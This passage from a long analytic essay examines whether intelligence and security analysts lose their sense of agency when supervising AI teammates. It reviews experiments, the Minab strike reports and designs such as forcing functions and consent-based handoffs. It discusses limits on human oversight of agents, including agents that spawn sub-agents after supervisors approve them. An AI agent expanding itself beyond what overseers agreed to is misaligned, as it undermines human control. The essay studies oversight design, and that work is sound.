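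As practitioners delegated more, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that people would miss by relying too much on the machine. Thurner and colleagues had listed over-reliance among five risks for participants to discuss, which may have made it more prominent. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of the complaints about weak models are out of date. The interviews also record what practitioners believe, and nobody measured how many attacks the practitioners missed.

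In other studies of security staff, AI gave more limited help. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. Nearly a third of the queries were about the meaning of commands, and about a fifth were about writing and editing. Using GPT-4 as a tool in this way takes little control away from analysts. The survey also covers Microsoft's trial of its own product, Security Copilot, in which 149 novices worked about 26 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurately.

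Banstola and colleagues describe a comparison more relevant to control, in which 18 analysts worked on summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while those that people wrote with its help took less effort and were easier to read.

### The gap in intelligence analysis

There is much less published research on working intelligence analysts. Coscia and Endert gave six US analysts an hour each to use their document system with 845 fictional news reports about a kidnapping. The analysts mainly tried features that saved them from reading. All six had concerns about trusting or understanding the output. When the system failed to produce one fact, an analyst could not tell whether the fact was missing from the documents or the language model had failed to find it.

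The discarded informant's report creates the same difficulty, but here it arose within an hour without anyone staging it. However, the session had no comparison group and no measure of how good the analysts' conclusions were. The system also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and a current model would probably miss less.

The wider research on open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly or commercially available information, has the same gap. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. They found plenty of work on collecting and analysing information but little on verification, reporting or decision support. Few of the studies involved human analysts in evaluation. More than 20 listed invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence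 system produced them. The rate was 4 per cent under favourable conditions. Researchers had tested agents only in conditions where no one was trying to deceive them.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI collect and sort information while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. This is a reasonable precaution, but their review found that the tasks left to analysts are the least studied, so there is little evidence that analysts can do them well when a machine has done the rest. They chose the studies they reviewed, and another team might have chosen somewhat different ones, but only a very different selection would fill this gap.

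### Better than a person, worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall appeared in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did relatively better when the task was to create something. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better.

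An analyst does both kinds of work, since she decides whether to believe an informant and creates an assessment. The averages therefore do not settle how well she would do with a machine teammate. Most studies of analytic work also leave out the comparison those averages highlight, between the AI alone and a person working with it. Ma and colleagues, for example, did not report how well the AI's own sheet would have scored, so it is unclear whether their participants improved on it or made it worse.

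Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyzed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with AI help. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o would have been more accurate alone. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, weighting it better raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with a weaker model. These people lost accuracy by trusting the AI too little, which is the opposite problem from missing its failures.

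The same researchers explain mathematically how agreement with a machine can mislead. In their model, a person who ignores any overlap between her evidence and the machine's combines the two like this:

total evidence = her evidence + trust × machine's evidence

Suppose evidence of smuggling gets a positive score and evidence of ordinary trade gets a negative one (the values are invented). The analyst has read the informant's report, which scores +2, and has good private grounds for believing the partner agency, which score −3. Her total is −1, so she should clear the shipment. The machine has seen only the informant's report and recommends an inspection. If she trusts it fully and treats its advice as new evidence, she adds another +2, reaches +1 and orders an inspection because she has counted the informant's report twice.

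If she gave the machine's evidence a weight of 0.4, her total would be −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and she would still clear the shipment. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who overlooks shared evidence. The model also implies that a more capable machine can make such a person less accurate. If she trusts the machine fully, this can happen once she already holds more than half of the evidence it uses. The experiment had too little overlap in evidence to establish how often people overlook what they share with the machine.

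A machine teammate that learns from an analyst's own searches could rely on much of the same information she does. When its conclusion matches hers, it may be repeating what it learned from her.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, in the campaign. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

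The reported causes of the strike have different implications for analyst control. Outdated intelligence can mislead even an analyst who chose every source herself. If people ignored warnings, someone had noticed a problem but could not or did not stop the strike. Over-reliance on AI comes closest to what Wenskovitch and colleagues feared, but people who felt fully in control could also over-rely on it because of time pressure or misplaced trust.

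To blame lost control, investigators would have to establish who reviewed the target, what evidence the reviewers could see, and whether they had the time and authority to reject the target. Investigators would also need a reason to think that people with more control would have recognised the school. These findings still would not show how much control the reviewers felt they had, and nobody is known to have asked them at the time.

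## Whether losing the sense of agency itself harms performance

People who supervise machines often feel less in control and often miss the machines' failures. Feeling less in control may cause them to miss the failures, or automation may cause both separately.

### The mediation hypothesis

Pagliari and colleagues describe the sense of agency as a "potential mediator" of the out-of-the-loop problem, an idea they credit to a 2019 paper by Berberian. As a mediator, it would be the middle step in a causal chain: automation lowers the sense of agency, which then makes people worse at noticing, understanding and correcting failures. Wenskovitch and colleagues' argument about analysts depends on the same step.

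The idea that losing the sense of agency harms performance began as a conjecture. In their 2012 review of supervision tasks, Berberian and colleagues listed the usual explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem: falling vigilance, complacency and poor situation awareness. They thought these explanations had masked an earlier question about how a supervisor in control differs from a complacent one. They stated their "belief" that research on agency would help answer it. Their flight-simulator experiment of the same year left the link between agency and performance for later research.

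Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency could harm performance by affecting attention, the brain's response to errors, memory and willingness to make an effort. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with key presses, tones and pictures, which are very different from a supervisor's task of catching a machine's mistakes.

### Attention and error signals

Pagliari and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Wen and Haggard, which suggests that people monitor events effectively when they control them and pay little attention to events they don't control. An analyst might therefore follow her own queries closely and ignore what the machine deletes. But she actually has less control over the deletions, so the finding cannot show whether her feeling of control matters in itself.

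If a weaker sense of agency dampens the brain's response to errors, a supervisor might take less notice of a machine's mistakes. When people press the wrong key, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within about a tenth of a second. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that a similar response occurs about a quarter of a second after people see another person or a machine make a mistake. Some experiments found weaker responses to bad outcomes when people felt less agency, and another found them when people's minds wandered.

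Two of the experiments cited for this route support it less well than Pagliari and colleagues suggest. In *Whodunnit?*, Kühn, Nenchev and colleagues (2011) first taught 17 people that one key produced a high tone and another a low one. They then told participants that an experimenter behind a screen might be producing some of the tones. The computer actually played every tone in response to the participant's own key press, sometimes after a delay and sometimes at the wrong pitch. Three seconds after each tone, participants rated whether they or the other person had caused it.

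Kühn and colleagues compared brain responses to identical tones that participants either did or did not attribute to themselves. A response that usually grows when something unexpected happens was stronger for tones they did not attribute to themselves. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its results and discussion agree on this direction.) The response came before the judgement and predicted it, so it seems likelier that an odd-sounding tone made people feel less agency than that feeling less agency changed how they heard the tone.

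Bednark and Franz (2014), in *Agency attribution*, also studied people who acted in the presence of someone else. Both the brain's response to correct outcomes and participants' judgements about who had caused them varied with how soon the outcomes followed the participant's action. When the timing was ambiguous, a brain response linked to unexpected events indicated whom participants would credit. Neither experiment required participants to find a mistake.

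A study in Giersiepen's doctoral thesis comes closer to the evidence required to support the hypothesis. It reports that, while learning, people monitored outcomes more when they had chosen their own actions, regardless of how useful the outcomes were. However, the freedom to choose is a form of actual control, and the outcomes followed from the participants' own actions.

Somon and colleagues concede that the relationship between control, responsibility and monitoring is "not clearly defined", and that most experiments on people watching machines make errors involved visible movements, such as an avatar reaching for an object. When a machine discards the port informant's report, nothing on the screen moves, so the analyst's brain may have no event to respond to, however much in control she feels.

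### Memory and effort

A stronger sense of agency might also help people remember what they have worked on. In *Sense of agency strengthens memory for self-caused spatial information*, Ren, Herbelin and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to sort pictures of objects into a left or right box by pressing a key. The picture sometimes moved the way they had chosen and sometimes the opposite way. People rated their control at 90 on average when the picture moved as they had chosen, and at 9 when it did not.

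An hour later, participants recognised about the same number of pictures from each condition. They remembered the correct side for 69 per cent of the recognised pictures that had moved as chosen and 50 per cent of the other recognised pictures, which is no better than guessing. They also wrongly believed that they had recognised more of the pictures they controlled. A sense of agency could therefore give an analyst unwarranted confidence in her memory of the file.

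The two conditions differed in more than how much control people felt. When a picture moved the wrong way, participants had to remember a position that contradicted their own choice. Some may have remembered the side they chose and others the side where the picture ended up, which could also produce an average of 50 per cent. Within each condition, people's ratings of control did not predict their memory, but the ratings varied too little for a good test.

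Other findings are mixed. *Sense of agency may not improve recollection and familiarity in recognition memory* (Tsuji and Imaizumi, 2022) found no clear benefit for memory of words. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* reports that people tend to remember more when they have some control over what they learn, but most of the evidence comes from lists of unrelated items, whereas an analyst's reports form a connected story. Better memory might help an analyst notice that a report she filed last week has disappeared, but it cannot help her notice a report the machine never showed her.

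Effort is the most plausible of the four routes, because checking a machine's work is tedious and a person who feels like a bystander may not bother. Pagliari and colleagues cite research linking the sense of agency to motivation and willingness to make an effort. They also describe drivers who braked later in an emergency when using cruise control, and others who hit an object in the road even though the car's reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes ahead.

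These driving results fit the idea that people disengage, but they don't show that a lost sense of agency was the reason. Someone using cruise control may simply have her foot further from the brake. Effort may also produce the sense of agency rather than result from it, as Vantrepotte and colleagues suggested for people working with an unreliable machine.

### Balloons that burst

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested statistically whether the sense of agency mediates an effect of automation on risk-taking, rather than on performance. They used a game in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earns the player a little money. The player can stop at any time and keep the money, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable point, and the player then loses what they have earned on it. Players who pump more before stopping are taking more risk.

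In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons themselves. For the rest of the balloons, they started a computer that pumped until they stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, the students averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang did not measure the sense of agency in this experiment, and the students may have stopped the computer early for fear of reacting too late.

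The second experiment avoids that problem. The computer did all the pumping, and the 43 students could stop it at any time. The conditions differed only in how the pumping started. After each balloon, the students rated how much control they had felt over the inflation, from 1 to 7.

| How the pumping started | Felt control | Average pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Computer started it at a random time | 3.77 | 20.5 |
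| Player pressed a set key within two seconds of a prompt | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| Player pressed a set key when she liked | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| Player chose both the key and the time | 5.12 | No significant difference from the row above |

Chen and Zhang then split the effect of automation on pumping into two parts. The indirect effect is the part that runs through felt control:

indirect effect = effect of automation on felt control × change in pumps per point of felt control

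The averages in the table imply that each step up in automation lowered felt control by about 0.46 points. The indirect effect was −0.44 pumps per step, so each point of felt control went with roughly one extra pump. The remaining effect of automation, the direct effect, was not significant, and Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of agency completely mediates the effect of automation.

In the third experiment, 51 students had a warning system that flashed when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared for 80, 50 or 20 per cent of balloons, and players knew the rate in advance. With the most reliable system, they felt more in control and averaged 37.4 pumps, compared with 32.5 with the least reliable one. The indirect effect through felt control was 0.55 pumps and the direct effect was 2.14, so felt control accounted for about a fifth of the total effect.

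### Why mediation does not prove causation

Chen and Zhang assigned the type of automation but not how much control players felt. Their experiment therefore supports an effect of automation type on felt control, but the link between felt control and pumping is only a correlation. Several things could produce that correlation even if felt control did not affect pumping.

Players rated their sense of control after each balloon. A player who had pumped many times without a burst had just earned more money, and people report more control after succeeding. The long run of pumps could therefore have raised her rating, rather than a sense of control leading her to pump more. Pagliari and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of agency followed performance even when people knew that outside factors had largely determined how well they did. Players who were concentrating well or in a confident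 mood might also have both felt more control and pumped more.

The mediation analysis pooled all participants' balloons, so it mixed differences between people with changes within each person. Bold people may both give high ratings and pump more. Such differences do not fully explain the result, because a separate comparison found that players pumped more on balloons where they felt more control (22.5 pumps versus 19.8). But that comparison cannot rule out an effect of success or mood.

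Other details also count against complete mediation. Felt control rose by half a point when players could choose the key as well as the time, but pumping did not change significantly. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because the estimated direct effect of −0.001 is far from the middle of its confidence interval, which runs from −0.10 to 0.34.

Chen and Zhang describe an earlier experiment by Karsh and colleagues (2021) that used the same game and varied the delay between a key press and its effect. People took more risks when the effect was immediate, even if they had not noticed the delay in the other condition, so a conscious feeling of lost control is unlikely to explain the difference.

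Even if felt control did make players bolder, boldness is not the same as good performance. In the first experiment, balloons burst somewhere between the 2nd and the 45th pump. If every point in that range was equally likely, a player who always stops after *n* pumps earns on average:

average earnings = *n* × (45 − *n*) / 44

This gives earnings of 0.102 yuan at 15 pumps and 0.108 yuan at 17. Earnings peak at 22 or 23 pumps and then fall. By this measure, players were too cautious and taking more risk raised earnings, but only because of how the researchers had set up the game.

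For an analyst, clearing one more shipment without opening the file might be the equivalent of another pump. If feeling less control makes her more cautious, she may check more and catch more of the machine's errors, which is the opposite of what the mediation hypothesis predicts.

### Announcing the next move

The experiments closest to a supervisor's job are in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, who had participants supervise simulated aircraft. In two experiments, messages about the system's next action made participants more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, report that the messages also increased participants' sense of control.

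Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency may explain this. A message that the aircraft is about to turn left makes the operator think of the turn before it happens, so the turn should feel more like her own.

The message also tells her what to expect, so she can see at once if the aircraft turns right instead. That could improve her performance even if she felt no more in control. In supervision, such a message changes both what people know and how much in control they feel, whereas the instructions in Wegner's mirror experiment were of no practical use to the people who heard them.

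Earlier evidence suggests that showing people what the automation intends doesn't always strengthen their sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues' 2012 review describes a preliminary experiment in which participants guided a partly automated robot around obstacles in a video game, with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority over its speed and direction. Their sense of control varied with their share of authority and how well they did, but seeing what the automation intended made no difference.

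In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues did find a benefit. People felt more agency, were more confident and performed better when a system gave them additional information about its decision. This result has the same ambiguity, since all three could have improved because people understood the decision better.

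Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing when the message appears and what it contains. Some participants would read what the machine was about to do, while others would read the same message just after it had acted, but still in time to correct the action. As in the mirror experiment, late messages should not strengthen the feeling of control. If they still helped people catch errors as much as early ones did, the information would be enough to explain the benefit. A third group could read only that the machine was about to act, a warning with no details to check.

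In the shipment example, the machine might display a message that it will search the customs records for March. The analyst knows the ship sailed in April, so she can correct the search whether or not she feels a sense of agency over it. Le Goff and colleagues' results support giving her the message, but they don't show that the message works because of her sense of agency.

### Other reasons to miss an error

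Automation can also harm performance through missing information, low workload, misplaced trust and lost practice. Each could lower an analyst's sense of agency at the same time, which would make that loss look like the cause of the poorer performance.

Missing information is the simplest explanation for poor performance. An analyst who has never seen an informant's report cannot weigh it. Even if she has all the facts, she may not have thought through what they mean, as happened with people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

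In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments, the people who only watched the gauges did best, although they had even less to control than the others. Nobody measured their sense of agency, but their success shows that people can supervise well without taking part in the work, though an analyst with little to do may stop paying attention.

Misplaced trust can lead an analyst to skip checks even when she feels completely in charge. She may have chosen the machine, written its instructions and kept the right to overrule it, but see no reason to do so because the machine was correct the last fifty times.

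Lost practice can also harm performance without much loss of control. The Polish endoscopists still carried out the examinations themselves when they had AI, so a loss of agency seems unlikely to explain their poorer results without it.

In several experiments, people's feelings also did not match their performance. Chambon and Haggard's participants felt more in control when they did worse, as did people guiding the robot arm. The nuclear crews reported more difficulties but performed no worse. Ma and colleagues' negotiators did better with AI, with no detectable change in decision agency.

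These results show that felt control is a poor guide to performance in general. The mediation hypothesis is about noticing and correcting the machine's failures, so these results do not refute it. The driving experiment by George and colleagues included such failures, and slower drivers reported more control, but the experiment could not establish why.

Losing the sense of agency could itself harm performance, particularly if it makes people less willing to check the machine's work. But missing information and misplaced trust already explain most of what experiments have found. At present, a lost sense of agency is more plausible as a minor contributor than as the main reason supervisors miss failures.

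### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would give two groups of analysts the same information and authority, make one group feel more in control, and then have the machine make mistakes.

Each analyst would assess 20 fictional shipments with a machine teammate. Before each case, she would rank three lines of inquiry, knowing that the machine would follow her ranking. For one group, the screen would respond to the ranking immediately and describe each search as the analyst's own. For the other, it would respond a few seconds later and describe the same search as the machine's. Everyone would have the same documents and working time, and could reopen discarded reports, repeat searches and reject the machine's conclusion.

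The researchers would have to confirm that they had changed the analysts' sense of agency and little else. After a few practice cases without errors, analysts would rate their control over the search, the evidence and the conclusion. They would also rate their workload and their trust in the machine, and answer questions about how the machine works. If one group trusted the machine more or understood it better, that could explain any difference in performance.

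The hardest part may be changing the sense of agency enough. The irrelevant flash in Nakashima and Kumada's experiment raised ratings of control only slightly. Ren and colleagues changed ratings greatly, but by making the pictures move the wrong way, which also changed participants' actual control. If a new screen design barely changed analysts' sense of agency, finding no difference in performance would be weak evidence that the feeling doesn't matter. The researchers would therefore need a pilot study to find a design that clearly changes it.

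The machine would make the same mistakes for everyone. In two cases, it would discard a decisive report as a duplicate, while another document still mentioned that report, so that an attentive analyst could notice the gap. In two others, it would have all the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. Because an analyst could catch every error by rejecting everything, the score would also have to count false alarms:

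score = share of wrong assessments caught − share of sound assessments rejected

In a final case, the machine would stop halfway and the analyst would finish alone, which would measure return-to-manual performance as well.

Half of each group would also receive a list of everything the machine had discarded. This would show how the effect of the feeling compares with the effect of information. The following invented scores show what different explanations predict:

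| Explanation | No list, weaker feeling | No list, stronger feeling | List, weaker feeling | List, stronger feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost agency causes the harm | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Missing information causes it | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Missing information causes it, and feeling in control makes people less watchful | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

In the last row, a design that restored only the feeling of agency would make analysts worse at catching errors. An experiment that measured only their satisfaction would not detect this.

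The groups would need to be much larger than in most research on agency. A common rule of thumb for comparing two percentages is:

people needed per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two percentages and *d* is the difference between them. If 40 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other catch a particular error, *p* is 0.45 and *d* is 0.10, so each group needs about 400 people. Giving each person several errors to find would reduce that number. Even so, the 17 people in the experiment by Kühn and colleagues, or the 43 to 55 in each balloon experiment, would probably be too few to detect such a difference between two groups.

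A single session could still miss an effect that takes time to appear. An analyst who feels like a bystander may check carefully for an afternoon because the task is new and a researcher is interested in her work, but she might stop doing so after six months. Repeating the staged errors over several months of ordinary work would show whether a weak sense of agency gradually reduces the effort she puts into checking.

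## Ways to keep analysts in control and able to correct the machine

Until someone runs such an experiment, organisations must design analysts' work without knowing how much the feeling of control itself matters. They can still ask what a proposed remedy would change.

| What changes | Examples | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual control | Asking for consent before the machine takes over a task; limiting the number of agents per person | The analyst can stop or redirect the work before an error spreads | Slower work |
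| Information | Confidence displays; lists of discarded reports | She can see that something may be wrong | More to read |
| Practice | Thinking before seeing the machine's answer; regular work without the machine | She keeps the knowledge and skill to judge the answer | Time and effort |
| Only the feeling | Buttons and labels that suggest influence she lacks | She may stay more engaged | False reassurance |

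Many remedies do more than one of these things. For example, a message about the machine's next search informs the analyst and may also make the search feel more like her own.

### Thinking first

Some designs make people work on a problem before they see or use the machine's answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

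Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps online. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they did as follows:

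| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of right choices, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the suggestion. Over all the pictures, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72 per cent to 67.

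Participants also found the system more complex when it had a forcing function. Those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chose the design its users liked most could easily choose a bad one.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore could not show whether people benefited from thinking or merely from a delay. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the two. They asked 398 people to write an argument about the four-day working week, using two favourable and two critical summaries of evidence. There were four conditions:

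- **Human-Only:** participants had no AI.
- **Standard Chatbot:** the AI would write text for them from the start.
- **Engage-to-Unlock:** the AI offered only guidance until the participant's draft contained a position and a supporting point. It would then write text too.
- **Time-Matched Unlock:** the AI became able to write text after the same delay as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever the participant had written by then.

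Everyone then worked without AI help to check eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| | Human-Only | Standard Chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-Matched Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 22.6 min | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
| Checking time | 21.0 min | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
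| Share of the essay copied from the AI | None | 47% | 27% | 25% |

The Engage-to-Unlock group spent almost five minutes longer writing than the chatbot group and almost five minutes less checking. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups, ranging from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent, and participants overall identified only about half of the flawed passages. An analyst working this way would spend less time checking but miss just as many errors.

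The Engage-to-Unlock group rated their control over the writing somewhat higher than the chatbot group did, but this difference was not significant either (p = .085). Making people earn the AI's help did not noticeably weaken their sense of agency. The Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than the chatbot group, but not significantly more frustration.

Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking helped participants understand the sources, which later made checking faster. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Human-Only group did all their own thinking and still took 21 minutes to check the passages. Conversation with the AI may also have helped, since the Engage-to-Unlock group sent it more messages than the other two AI groups did.

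The comparison with the time-matched group is less reliable than the one with the chatbot group. The researchers recruited the time-matched participants later instead of assigning them at random, and a faulty timer prevented 14 of the 94 from getting the AI's full help on schedule.

Having analysts think before they see the machine's findings may also be a bad idea when time is short. Su and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) in which early access to AI supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. An analyst with 20 minutes before a ship sails may do better to see the machine's findings immediately.

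Even an analyst who judges the case before seeing the machine's analysis must then make sense of an analysis she did not produce. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out that she has to reason backwards from the machine's conclusion, and that her first answer may anchor her. As alternatives, they discuss a machine that presents evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, and a machine that asks questions to prompt her to examine her own reasoning.

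Their paper is conceptual, but the experiment by Irons and colleagues gives the first alternative some support, because people caught far more errors when shown relevant paragraphs than when shown an argument for the answer. Letting analysts direct the machine's analysis may not be enough to make the work feel like their own, since it produced no detectable gain in agency or ownership among the negotiators Ma and colleagues studied.

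### Telling the analyst what the machine intends

Laboratory priming and Le Goff and colleagues' messages about a system's next action both suggest that advance information can strengthen the sense of agency. A machine can also display how confident it is in its choice, and *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* found that this kind of display strengthened people's sense of agency.

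People also reported putting less effort into the task when they saw the display, as Vantrepotte and colleagues note in their 2023 follow-up. That may have been sensible, because a good confidence display shows people which decisions need little thought. But the lower effort counts against the idea that analysts who feel more in control will necessarily work harder at checking.

The follow-up, in which participants avoided a cloud of dots, showed another mismatch. The display improved their choices only when they worked with the most reliable machine, but made them more satisfied only when they worked with the least reliable one. Analysts might therefore appreciate a confidence display most when they work with an unreliable machine, even if it doesn't improve their decisions there.

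The researchers had matched the displayed confidence to the machine's reliability and the difficulty of each trial. A machine teammate's confidence figure may not be matched in this way. If the machine has discarded the port informant's report as a duplicate, it will calculate its confidence from the remaining file, and the figure may be high because the contrary evidence is missing. A list of discarded reports would be more useful to the analyst than a percentage.

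Wenskovitch and colleagues also recommend that analysts and machines maintain common ground, which *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* defines as the knowledge, facts and beliefs that participants in a joint activity share. In 2019, Fallon and colleagues argued that autonomy alone does not make a machine a teammate. As Wenskovitch and colleagues summarise the argument, people may lose trust in a machine and rely on it less if they lack common ground with it, so the machine should keep its human partner informed and stay informed itself.

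Suppose the machine reports that it has merged two messages from the port. The analyst replies that they came from different people, and the machine separates them and keeps later messages from those people separate too. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* describes such exchanges between people and machines as typically "one-sided and fixed." Fallon warned in a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory article (PNNL, 2021) that a person may lose track of a machine that observes and acts but does not communicate.

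PNNL has since described Teammate, a project to build an analytic assistant on this principle. These are proposals and design work, and they do not show that analysts with more common ground catch more errors.

More communication means more interruptions. Peters, Bradley and Marshall-Bradley (2019) proposed using the topics of a team's communication to infer when one task has ended and another is about to begin, so that a machine can interrupt between tasks. Wenskovitch and colleagues say that interrupting at these times strengthens the person's feelings of control and agency. However, accurate predictions of these pauses are not evidence that people feel more in control, or notice more errors, when they are interrupted during them.

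*Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1998) compared several other ways of managing interruptions in an experiment with 36 people and found evidence of trade-offs among them. In the shipment case, for example, holding messages until the analyst has finished reading would be fine for a notice about a duplicate report but would delay an urgent warning that the ship is leaving.

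### Changing who does what

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between person and machine as conditions change. A typical system estimates a person's workload from signs such as heart rate, pupil size and where she is looking. It takes over tasks when she seems overloaded and returns them when she has too little to do. This could avoid both exhaustion and idle watching. But if the machine decides when to take over, the analyst loses control over how tasks are divided as well as over the tasks themselves.

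In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust developed better when the automation switched in response to changes in their condition or events in the task, made the switch visible and let them quickly override it. Switching triggered by performance could weaken trust, narrow attention and make skills harder to retain if it was opaque or badly timed.

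An experiment with 24 US Army aviators suggests that getting the operator's consent may matter more than explaining the automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had each aviator complete four sessions of a simulated multi-part task. Depending on the session, the display either showed or hid the automation's state and reasons, and either the automation took over by itself or the aviator decided whether to activate it.

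Aviators who could decide whether to hand off control kept a better understanding of the situation during handoffs, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time watching tasks it had already taken over. Displays of the automation's state and reasons increased workload and worsened comprehension. Voluntary handoffs with a simple display worked best, and forced handoffs with a detailed display worked worst.

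This seems to conflict with Johnson's finding that people benefit from seeing why control is changing. But the aviators were doing several things at once, so a detailed display gave them one more thing to read. An analyst can often stop and study an explanation. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such details on demand or only during certain phases of the task. That would suit analysts too, as long as the machine always shows warnings about missing evidence.

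An analyst's consent means little if she receives more requests than she can consider. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that AI agents increase the load on supervisors and shorten the time available to intervene. Agents can also add sub-agents while they work, so the number of agents may change after the supervisor has agreed to the arrangement. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They did not assess how well people can supervise such systems, because that requires research on human participants.

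How to keep analysts in control is an urgent question. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on the number of agents one analyst can supervise:

number of agents = checking time available per hour / (results per agent per hour × time to check each result)

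Suppose each agent produces three results an hour and the analyst needs five minutes to check each one (both figures are invented). Checking one agent's results then takes 15 minutes of each hour. She could supervise four agents if she did nothing else, or two if she kept half her time for her own reading. The real limit would be lower, because this calculation leaves out the time she needs to switch between cases and correct errors. A dashboard like the one Long and colleagues tested could help her notice finished results, but it would not shorten the time she needs to understand them.

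The analyst also needs to practise the tasks she may have to take back. The decline among the Polish endoscopists is a reason to schedule regular work without the machine, although it does not prove that the machine caused the loss of skill. Research on education suggests that the kind of help matters as well as the amount. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which unrestricted access to a chatbot impaired students' later independent performance, but carefully designed safeguards reduced the harm. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that AI could improve people's later unaided writing when it gave them useful examples to learn from.

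None of these experiments shows how many cases an analyst should work through by hand. Manual work is slower and may be less accurate, but it has a second benefit if the organisation later compares the analyst's results with the machine's. It can then discover errors that nobody would have noticed in ordinary use. If the machine is wrong in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include at least one error is:

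chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the machine is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, an analyst who reworks a sample of 20 has a 56 per cent chance of encountering at least one error, rising to 87 per cent with a sample of 50. The analyst must still recognise the error when their result differs from the machine's. The sample should include shipments that the machine has cleared, because people are least likely to re-examine those.

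### One design for the shipment task

Nobody has tested the following design as a whole, but most of its parts draw on the evidence above. The design puts the analyst's own thinking first, lets the machine gather and arrange evidence, and leaves the judgement to her.

Before she sees the machine's account, the analyst reads the manifest and a few raw reports, selected by a fixed rule instead of the machine's ranking. She then writes a short note that settles:

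- the question, and what would make the shipment suspicious
- at least two hypotheses, with a provisional judgement between them
- the sources that the search must cover, such as the port informant and the company register
- a finding that would change her mind.

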